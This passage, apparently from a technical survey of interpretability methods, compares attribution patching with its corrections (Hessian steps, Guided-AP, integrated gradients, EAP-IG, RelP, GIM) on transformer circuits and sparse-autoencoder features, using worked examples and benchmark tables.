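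The full Hessian would be enormous for a language model, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. A second backward pass can compute this Hessian-vector product by differentiating g · δ. Zhang and Wang measured a running time just under three times that of plain attribution patching.

Correcting for curvature doesn't help in the ReLU example. The ReLU is off at the corrupted point, so its gradient and second derivative are both zero, and the corrected estimate for a is still 0. R would be 0 divided by 0, but Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite whenever the estimate is zero, so the variable is still flagged. The correction helps only slightly with saturated attention. In the earlier example, it raises the estimated fall in the attention weight from 0.01 to 0.06, while the real fall is 0.96.

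Their multi-step version handles such cases better. It splits the patch into K equal steps and calculates a new gradient and correction at the start of each. With five steps in the ReLU example, the steps start at a = 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 0 at the first three and 3 at the last two, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, against a true effect of 3.

### Where the curvature comes from

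Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the layers after the patched component rather than to the component's own nonlinearity. The second derivative of M with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's activation function alone across three models, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). When they corrected the estimates using only the activation function's second derivative, the error rose above 750%.

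The conclusion is hard to dispute for attention heads, because a head's output is added to the residual stream, so any curvature has to come from later layers. It is much less secure for neurons. By the chain rule, a neuron's own curvature affects M in proportion to the slope of M with respect to the neuron's output. The local correction, as Zhang and Wang write it, leaves out this slope, so its failure is weak evidence for the conclusion.

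Their measurements also suggest that the neuron's nonlinearity contributes to the error. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% when they patched the neurons' inputs and 6.2% when they patched the outputs. A real patch has the same effect either way, so the gap must come from the activation function between input and output. Kramár and colleagues scored neuron outputs for this reason.

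Estimates are also less accurate for larger components. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1% for single attention heads but 45.4% for the whole residual stream at one position. Estimates for individual SAE features in GPT-2 small, by contrast, had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the real effects.

### How much the correction helps

The main test covers the five heads with the largest real effects on each prompt. Zhang and Wang average the absolute errors of these heads' scores and divide the average by the range of the real effects. "Later year" is the task of completing a date range.

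| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual recall | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
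| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

These results are more mixed than the paper's headline claim that one step cuts the error on attention heads by 72% to 90%. That range matches its figures for the median error over all heads, but not its figures for the five most important heads. In GPT-2 small, one step reduced the error on those five by only a third.

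On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, using one quadratic step more than doubled the error, because the patches are so large that a quadratic curve fitted at the starting point overshoots. Using five steps fixes the overshoot but only brings the error to 18.0%, compared with 22.3% for plain attribution patching. The five-step version is about as accurate as integrated gradients with the same amount of compute. GIM, which changes how gradients flow through the softmax, did worse than plain attribution patching on nearly every task.

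The correction can greatly change the estimate for an individual head. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest real effect on the indirect object task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so keeping only the top 20 heads would miss it. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, which marks the original estimate as untrustworthy. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but their labels need checking because they describe head 9.9 as working against the answer and head 10.7 as a Name Mover, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found.

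With the correction, the 20 highest-scoring heads were exactly the 20 with the largest real effects, whereas attribution patching had found 19 of them. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567. The correction mainly helps a few heads whose effects had been badly underestimated.

### Flagging unreliable scores

Zhang and Wang suggest scoring every component with attribution patching, flagging those with a high R, and correcting only the flagged ones. They tested how well the flag detects errors of more than 50% on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At a threshold of R = 0.3, it flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those with such errors, but only 36% of the flagged components had one.

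These figures imply that about 16% of the components had errors above 50%, so a flagged component was a little over twice as likely as an average one to have an error that large. The flag is useful for deciding which scores to check, but too weak to justify discarding a score.

In GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads flagged at a lower threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full benefit with 28% of the computation. However, calculating R for a component already includes calculating its one-step correction, so flagging saves computation only if the next step requires more of it, as the multi-step correction does.

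Zhang and Wang describe calculating one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading each component's correction off the result. But that product treats all the components as changing at once, so it includes interactions between them that don't occur when a patch changes only one. Calculating a separate product for each component avoids this, but each product takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while a real patch takes only one forward pass.

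### Correcting with a few exact measurements

Two of the same researchers later compared these costs directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a small number of real patches to learn how attribution patching goes wrong, and then adjust the scores they didn't check. For the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, their method, Guided-AP, has three steps:

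1. Rank the neurons by the size of their scores, divide the ranking into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each. Take the median of the 64 errors.
2. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest scores among the rest.
3. Keep the 256 exact effects, and add the median error to the other 14,080 scores.

A single shift can improve thousands of scores because the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases (each case is one prompt and one layer), at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign.

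Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 30 prompts per task. They measured error as the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects. In this table, the Hessian corrections cover the 256 neurons with the largest scores, and the times are for the indirect object task.

| Method | Indirect object | Factual recall | Subject-verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
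| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Real patches for the largest scores | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 2.6 |
| One-step Hessian correction | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 18.7 |
| Five-step Hessian correction | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 2.7 |
| Real patches for all neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step Hessian correction took longer for 256 neurons than actually patching all 14,336. So, at least for neurons, it makes more sense to check a suspicious score by patching the neuron and measuring the effect. The Hessian correction would save time only if one Hessian-vector product could serve many components, but then the correction would again include interactions between those components.

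Guided-AP had the lowest error of the approximate methods on all three tasks, but the improvement was mostly in the scores of less important neurons. Patching the neurons with the largest scores was already enough to find nearly all of the ten with the largest effects. The better estimates therefore matter much more for an analysis that uses all the scores than for one that needs only a shortlist of important neurons.

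The sample in the first step also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest scores instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings and almost doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks.

A second version of the method relies on a component's tendency to have similar errors on different prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues measured some attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated each head's average error, and used it to correct that head's average score on 100 new prompts. The correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' scores were large, and the errors there may not be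 typical.

### The errors that remain

The Hessian correction helps least on factual recall. Across the five models Zhang and Wang tested on this task, the error on the top five heads was still between 32% and 64% after five steps. A score with that much error may still help identify a head worth patching, but it can't replace measuring the patch's effect.

The cause of the error isn't clear. It seems unlikely to be the way Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual prompts, replacing one token with a random one, which is cruder than swapping one fact for another. They did the same on the date-range task, where the correction worked well in Llama-3.1-8B. Too few steps also seems an unlikely cause. Integrated gradients should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but it left almost the same error as the five-step correction in the three models where they ran it (40.6% versus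 40.7% in Gemma-2-2B, for example). Because the two approximations agree with each other but not with the measured effect, the estimates and the real patches may correspond to slightly different interventions, a possibility Zhang and Wang don't address.

The Guided-AP comparison also includes Gemma-2-9B, but its 1.83% error for factual recall doesn't contradict these figures. That error was measured for neurons rather than heads, with different corrupted prompts, and was summed over a whole layer, not just measured on the five most important components. An error rate for attribution patching is hard to interpret without these details.

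All of these corrections also estimate the effect of patching one component at a time. Even exact single effects may not add up to the effect of patching several components together, as the ReLU example showed. Correcting for interactions between pairs would take a number of Hessian-vector products that grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

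## What do path integrals and relevance rules change?

The Hessian correction and Guided-AP start from the ordinary gradient and correct the estimate. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a path between two inputs, and relevance propagation replaces it with hand-written rules at the operations where the gradient is misleading. Some of the resulting scores are better estimates of a patch's effect, but others estimate something else, which is why the same method can rank first in one comparison and last in another.

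### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to explain a prediction in terms of the network's inputs. The method compares an input x with a baseline x′. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, with t running from 0 to 1, and averages the gradient along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient from the point x′ + t(x − x′)

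In the ReLU example, M = 3 · ReLU(a + b − 1), the corrupted point (0, 0) can serve as the baseline, and the clean point is (2, 1). Along the line between them, a = 2t and b = t, so the ReLU's input is 3t − 1. The ReLU is off for the first third of the path, so the gradient there is 0. It is on for the rest, where the gradient is 3. The average gradient is therefore 2, which makes the attribution 2 × 2 = 4 for a and 1 × 2 = 2 for b.

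The two scores add up to 6, the whole change in M. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the chain rule, because each small step along the path changes M by the sum of every input's movement times its gradient, and the integral adds up these products separately for each input. Attribution patching scores don't always add up to the change in M. In this example they summed to −9 or 0, depending on which prompt supplied the gradient.

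Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points. With ten evenly spaced points (t = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), the ReLU is on at seven of them, so the average gradient is 2.1 and the scores total 6.3. The difference between 6.3 and 6 is sampling error, so completeness is a useful check on whether the software has sampled enough points.

Completeness means that the integrated gradients scores add up to the change in M from patching a and b together, but each score can differ from the effect of patching that variable alone. Removing a from the clean run lowers M by 6, and restoring it in the corrupted run raises M by 3, but its score is 4. For b, the same two patches change M by 3 and 0, and the score is 2.

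### What the baseline decides

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image classifiers and an all-zero embedding for text. Any input that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, whatever its role, so black pixels always score zero against a black baseline.

The baseline also affects how the method divides the total. Suppose the corrupted prompt in the ReLU example had left b at 1. M would still start at 0 and end at 6, but a would receive all 6 and b nothing. Both divisions satisfy completeness, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Circuit researchers normally use the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so the scores measure the same contrast as patching.

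The points between the two prompts remain artificial. The point halfway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "John" usually corresponds to no word, so the gradient there may reflect behaviour the model never shows on real text.

### From inputs to hidden units and edges

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended the method to hidden units in 2018, in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. The input still moves along the straight line, and every hidden unit changes as a result. The conductance of a unit h is the part of M's change that passes through it:

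conductance(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂h · dh/dt dt

If h is the output of the ReLU in the example, then M = 3h. The unit stays at 0 for a third of the path and then rises to 2, and the slope of M with respect to h is 3 throughout. Its conductance is therefore 3 × 2 = 6, which is the whole change in M because all of that change passes through the unit. The conductances of a whole layer add up to the change in M, provided nothing bypasses the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every attention and MLP layer, so the heads of one layer account for only part of the total.

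Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied path integrals to circuits in 2024, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), keeps the formula of edge attribution patching but averages the gradient over m points between the token embeddings of the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (u_corr − u_clean) · (average of ∂M/∂x_v over the m points)

Each point on the path takes one forward and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. Zhang and Wang timed both methods on the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small with 100 examples. EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds and plain edge attribution patching took 1.6 seconds. Averaging gradients along the path also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, since its gradient is guaranteed to be zero only at the clean end.

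EAP-IG can give a different answer from conductance. Conductance multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation at each point on the path, then adds up the products. EAP-IG averages the gradient over the path, then multiplies by the total change. The results match if the activation changes at a steady rate. But suppose M = h², with h as before. M rises from 0 to 4, and the conductance of h is 4. The gradient, 2h, averages only 4/3 over the path because h is zero for a third of it. Multiplying this average by the total change in h, which is 2, gives 2.67 instead of 4, so EAP-IG doesn't inherit completeness.

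### One component or everything at once

The path can also move only one activation, in a straight line from its clean value to its corrupted one, while later layers change in response. As the number of steps increases, the score converges to the exact effect of patching that activation, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the ReLU example, moving a from 2 to 0 while b stays at 1 gives −6, the exact noising effect. Moving a from 0 to 2 while b stays at 0 gives an average gradient of 1.5 and a score of 3, the exact denoising effect. The joint path gave a score of 4, which matches neither effect.

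Integrating gradients at one component at a time makes little sense as a shortcut for patching. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt with ten steps per head, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. Patching every head takes only 1,024 forward passes and involves no approximation. Per-head integrated gradients is therefore mostly useful as a reference point for judging other estimates.

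EAP-IG avoids this extra computation because all the edges change together. Each edge's score therefore combines its own effect with its interactions with all the others. The score estimates the edge's share of a joint change, as integrated gradients did for a and b.

### Replacing the gradient with rules

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. The method divides the output score among the inputs to the last layer, then divides each portion among the inputs to the layer before, and so on down to the network's input. Most of its rules are designed for conservation, meaning that the portions in each layer add up to the original score. An activation's relevance is its value times a propagation coefficient ρ, which replaces the gradient in gradient times activation.

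Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put this coefficient into the attribution patching formula:

score = (a_corr − a_clean) · ρ, with ρ from the clean prompt

RelP (relevance patching) takes as many passes as attribution patching, and its backward pass is the usual one except at certain operations:

| Operation | Rule | Models in which they applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | treat the divisor as a constant | all |
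| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | use the ratio of output to input as the slope | all |
| Linear layer | use the ordinary gradient | all |
| Product of two activations in a gated MLP | give each factor half | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | treat the attention weights as constants | none |

In GPT-2 and Pythia, then, RelP was attribution patching with only two changes.

The normalisation rule matters because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention and MLP layer. For example, a patch might change a two-entry stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the model divides the stream by its length and M is the first entry of the result, the true change in M is −1. But the gradient of M at (1, 0) is zero, because stretching the vector slightly doesn't affect the rescaled result and turning it slightly barely affects the first entry. Attribution patching therefore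 estimates a change of 0. The normalisation rule treats the divisor as a constant and gives −1, which is correct here because the patch leaves the length unchanged. Nanda had already identified layer normalisation as a main reason attribution patching does badly on the whole residual stream.

The rule for activation functions also replaces the local slope with a broader one, the ratio of output to input. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At an input of −1, its output is −0.159 and its slope is −0.083. Raising the input to 0 raises the output by 0.159, but the slope predicts a fall of 0.083. The ratio is 0.159, which predicts the change exactly because the patch ends at zero. If the input rises to 1 instead, the output rises by 1.0 and the ratio predicts 0.32, which has the right sign but is far too small. The rule doesn't fix the ReLU example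 either, because a ReLU that is off has an output of 0 and therefore a ratio of 0.

Treating attention weights as constants would restore conservation, but it would ignore every effect that passes through queries and keys, including almost all of the S-Inhibition Heads' influence. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule as an option but used the ordinary gradient for attention in their experiments.

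Sundararajan and colleagues objected to relevance propagation because its rules depend on how a network carries out a calculation, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different scores. The objection is weaker for internal variables than for inputs, since researchers studying internal variables want to know how the network calculates. But the rules still need evidence that they work, because nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the scores match the effects of an intervention.

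### How closely RelP matches patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models. They correlated each method's scores with the real effects of patching, separately for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
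|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and variable, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains for attention were mostly small, as expected when the attention rule is switched off.

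The largest gains, such as the rise in correlation from 0.01 to 0.96 in GPT-2 large, need careful interpretation because a few large values can dominate a correlation. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small works almost like a second embedding of the token, and attribution patching is especially unreliable there, so errors in that one layer may account for much of the low score. Correlation also ignores scale, so scores exactly ten times the real effects would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

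Qwen2-7B, the largest model, has the weakest correlations, between 0.55 and 0.62. One large model isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause, and all of these results come from a single task. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP selected circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation.

### When attention repairs itself

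GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications, also alters the backward pass, but with a different aim. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) start from an attention head that reads the same information from two positions. Suppose its attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at the three positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Blocking attention to either of the first two positions moves all the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Blocking both leaves only the third position, and the output falls to 0.

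The gradient has the same blind spot. If rⱼ is the score that position j has before the softmax, sⱼ its attention weight, and gⱼ the slope of M with respect to that weight, then

∂M/∂rⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When every position with a substantial weight has the same slope, each difference is either zero or multiplied by a tiny weight, so the gradient almost vanishes even though the positions matter jointly. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. By their criteria, it occurred in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

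AtP\* doesn't address this. Its attention fix is exact for a single patch, so it would correctly estimate no effect from blocking one of the two positions. GIM is meant to estimate the effect of blocking both. Edin and colleagues borrow an analogy from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, but it would be odd to conclude that neither soldier was responsible.

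GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves the scores before the softmax and evens out the weights. If the scores in the example are 5, 5 and 0, the weight of the third position rises from 0.003 to 0.039. The formula then gives a gradient of 0.019 for the first position, up from 0.0017.
2. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, as RelP does.
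3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two halves of a gated MLP.

The halving corrects for double counting. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, then at x = 3 their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting x to 0 lowers it by 180. The gradient is 120, so the linear estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the actual change. But if a component feeds only the query, the ordinary gradient is already right, and halving it makes the estimate half as large as it should be. Edin and colleagues accept that the correction is too coarse in such cases.

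They tested each change by removing it from the full method, using attribution to input words because it took less compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, they blanked out the highest-scoring words one by one and measured the average loss of output. Across five models, this loss averaged 0.66 for the full method, 0.47 without the normalisation change, 0.31 without the halving, and 0.66 without the softmax change. A companion test that blanks out the lowest-scoring words slightly favoured keeping the softmax change. On this evidence, GIM's advantage comes mainly from the normalisation and halving changes, which other researchers had proposed earlier, and less from the softmax change, which addresses attention self-repair.

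### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for methods like these. One track compares ways of finding circuits, and the other compares ways of finding variables inside activations. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

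In the circuit track, a method gives every edge a score. The benchmark keeps the edges with the highest scores, gives all the others their activations from a corrupted prompt, and calculates

faithfulness = (M of the circuit − M with every edge corrupted) / (M of the full model − M with every edge corrupted)

M is again the logit difference. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and plots it against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. For CMD, the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score.

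Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over the edges did best in this track. Edin and colleagues later ran GIM on the benchmark's public test set. These are averages over 11 combinations of model and task, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
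| EAP-IG, path between activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

On CPR, GIM beat both versions of EAP-IG in all 11 combinations. On CMD, it only tied with the better version, and plain edge attribution patching was almost as good.

A CPR of 2.13 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model did. Circuits can do this by leaving out edges that work against the answer, such as those from heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small. CPR thus credits a method for finding harmful edges and ranking them last, but a circuit with double the model's preference is not a faithful copy of the model. Edin and colleagues criticise CMD because it can penalise a method for finding harmful edges. A method that correctly gives such an edge a large negative score will add it to the circuit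 early, which can lower faithfulness and worsen the result.

Both metrics also give little weight to small circuits. With the sizes that Edin and colleagues list, circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer get about 7% of the weight, and those with at least half the edges get 65%. This weighting affects the random ranking's score, since a method that recovered nothing until it had restored the whole model would still have a CPR of 0.25.

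Later work has concentrated on combining methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies were especially effective in a competition held on the benchmark: combining several methods' scores and filtering out components whose contribution is unstable. Edin and colleagues' comparison includes one method that combines EAP-IG with a learned mask, for three pairs of model and task. Its CMD was between 0.02 and 0.04 in all three, and its CPR was always lower than GIM's, though only slightly in GPT-2 small.

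### Why exact effects can make a worse circuit

The same comparison includes a method that measures each edge with a real patch, which the gradient methods only approximate. It was too slow to run on most of the models, so only three cases are available. Each cell gives CPR and then CMD.

| Model and task | Real patch for each edge | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG (inputs) | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
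| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.20 / 0.03 | 1.85 / 0.03 | 2.24 / 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 2.02 / 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.85 / 0.07 | 1.16 / 0.08 | 2.47 / 0.10 |

Real patches gave the best circuits in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B they gave worse circuits than EAP-IG and GIM on both metrics. Their CMD in Qwen2.5-0.5B was also far worse than that of the crudest gradient method.

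This is probably because a circuit test corrupts all the excluded edges at once, whereas a patch corrupts only one. If two edges carry the same information, patching either alone has no effect. A ranking by single effects therefore puts both near the bottom, so the test corrupts both and the behaviour breaks. EAP-IG calculates its gradients while all the activations change together, and GIM is designed to give credit to redundant positions, so both are better suited to this test. The three cases are consistent with this explanation but too few to confirm it.

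The preference reverses when the goal is to estimate the effect of one patch. Zhang and Wang compared the methods on the five attention heads with the largest real effects, with the error measure from their test of the Hessian correction. The five-step correction and per-head integrated gradients each used ten backward passes per head.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Five-step Hessian correction | Integrated gradients | GIM |
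|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 24.8% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-410M, later year | 35.7% | 21.5% | 24.6% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |

Zhang and Wang ran both the Hessian correction and integrated gradients on nine tasks. The two methods were statistically tied on seven, and the Hessian correction did better on the other two. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, all except the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM was built for the faithfulness of circuits made of edges, so this result isn't evidence against using it for that purpose.

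Part of GIM's error is deliberate, because GIM gives credit to heads whose contributions are redundant. Patching one such head alone has an effect close to zero, so this measure counts the credit as error. The halving probably adds to the error. An effect that travels through the query of one later head passes through two multiplications, so GIM counts only a quarter of it, even though the patch may change nothing else in that calculation. The S-Inhibition Heads act this way, which may help explain the 54.7% in GPT-2 small.

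GIM also ranked heads less accurately than attribution patching, so a difference in scale alone can't explain the results. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, GIM's five highest-scoring heads included 75% of the five with the largest real effects, compared with 88% for attribution patching. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 24% for GIM and 46% for attribution patching.

Even when methods are judged against single patches, the result depends on which heads are included. In another of Zhang and Wang's tests, on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error over all attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But most heads do little on a given task and a researcher would normally ignore them, so a method can lower the median error while distorting the scores of the few heads that matter most.

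Neither comparison includes RelP; Zhang and Wang left it out because it had scored the model at a different level of detail. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared RelP with EAP-IG on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored attention heads and whole MLP layers, and the two methods' scores on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They then built a circuit for each task from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of their combined components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so switching the method changed the circuit more than switching the task did.

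## How does attribution work on sparse autoencoder features, and what does each method add?

Li and Subramani's circuits, like most found so far, consist of attention heads and MLP layers, each of which can have several functions. A high score for a head shows that it mattered, but not what information it carried. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide smaller variables that people can often name, such as a feature for California. But an SAE is usually trained only to reconstruct activations, without regard to the model's output. It identifies the features active on a prompt, sometimes hundreds per token, and a gradient then estimates which of them affected the answer.

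### The score of a feature

An SAE splits an activation x into features and a remainder ε, the reconstruction error:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Raising fᵢ slightly moves x along dᵢ, so the chain rule gives

∂M/∂fᵢ = dᵢ · ∂M/∂x

Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in the feature's activation:

score of feature i = (fᵢ,corr − fᵢ,clean) · (dᵢ · ∂M/∂x), with the gradient from the clean prompt

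When there is no second prompt, researchers usually use gradient times activation, fᵢ · (dᵢ · ∂M/∂x). As with edges, each extra feature takes only one more dot product.

Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 and feature B has an activation of 1, and both are off on the corrupted prompt. M has a slope of 0.1 along A's direction and 2 along B's. A's score is then −0.4 and B's is −2, even though A is four times as active.

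### The error term

The remainder ε gets a score too:

score of the error = (ε_corr − ε_clean) · ∂M/∂x

The constant b cancels between the two prompts, so the scores of all the features and the error add up exactly to the score of x. If x scores −3 in the example and A and B are the only features that change, the error accounts for the remaining −0.6. A circuit diagram that omits the error would leave out a fifth of the estimated effect.

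If researchers drop the reconstruction error ε from the model's computation, later layers receive the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. Any measured effect then combines the effect of the intervention with the damage from poor reconstruction. To avoid this, researchers change the feature and add ε back unaltered.

The size of the error is a poor guide to its importance, because even a small error can point in a direction M is very sensitive to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs whose errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuits severely reduced the model's performance, while removing the errors at the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

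### An inferred fact in Claude 3 Sonnet

Two studies from 2024 established the combination of SAEs and attribution. In one of them, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in production at Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

One of Templeton and colleagues' prompts was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The answer is Sacramento, but the prompt mentions neither California nor the Los Angeles Lakers. They used the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany" as the metric and scored every active feature by gradient times activation. They also measured the features' actual effects by setting them to zero one at a time.

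The five features with the largest real effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The same five had the highest attribution scores, in a different order. Sorting by activation would have placed most of the intermediate facts far down the list, with the Lakers feature 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution scores were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with three of the ten most active features.

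On this prompt and another about a person's mood, attribution correlated with the measured effects at about 0.81, and activation at 0.12. Templeton and colleagues also asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features didn't. This makes it less likely that the California feature mattered in the first prompt only because the model associates California with Bryant.

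Two prompts are a small sample, and Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the top features mostly reflected words in the input or output and revealed no intermediate step. All the features also came from one layer, so the scores can't show whether the model went from the Lakers to California and then to Sacramento. Anthropic's later attribution graphs include connections between features in different layers.

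### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues had already linked features across layers, though in the much smaller Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, and scored the features, the error terms and the connections between them. Attribution patching estimated most effects accurately but underestimated those in the first MLP layer and early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps.

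Marks and colleagues tested their method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. This comparison unfairly favours the features, because some nodes are error terms, each a whole vector that can carry many kinds of information. They acknowledge this, so they also tested circuits without the error terms.

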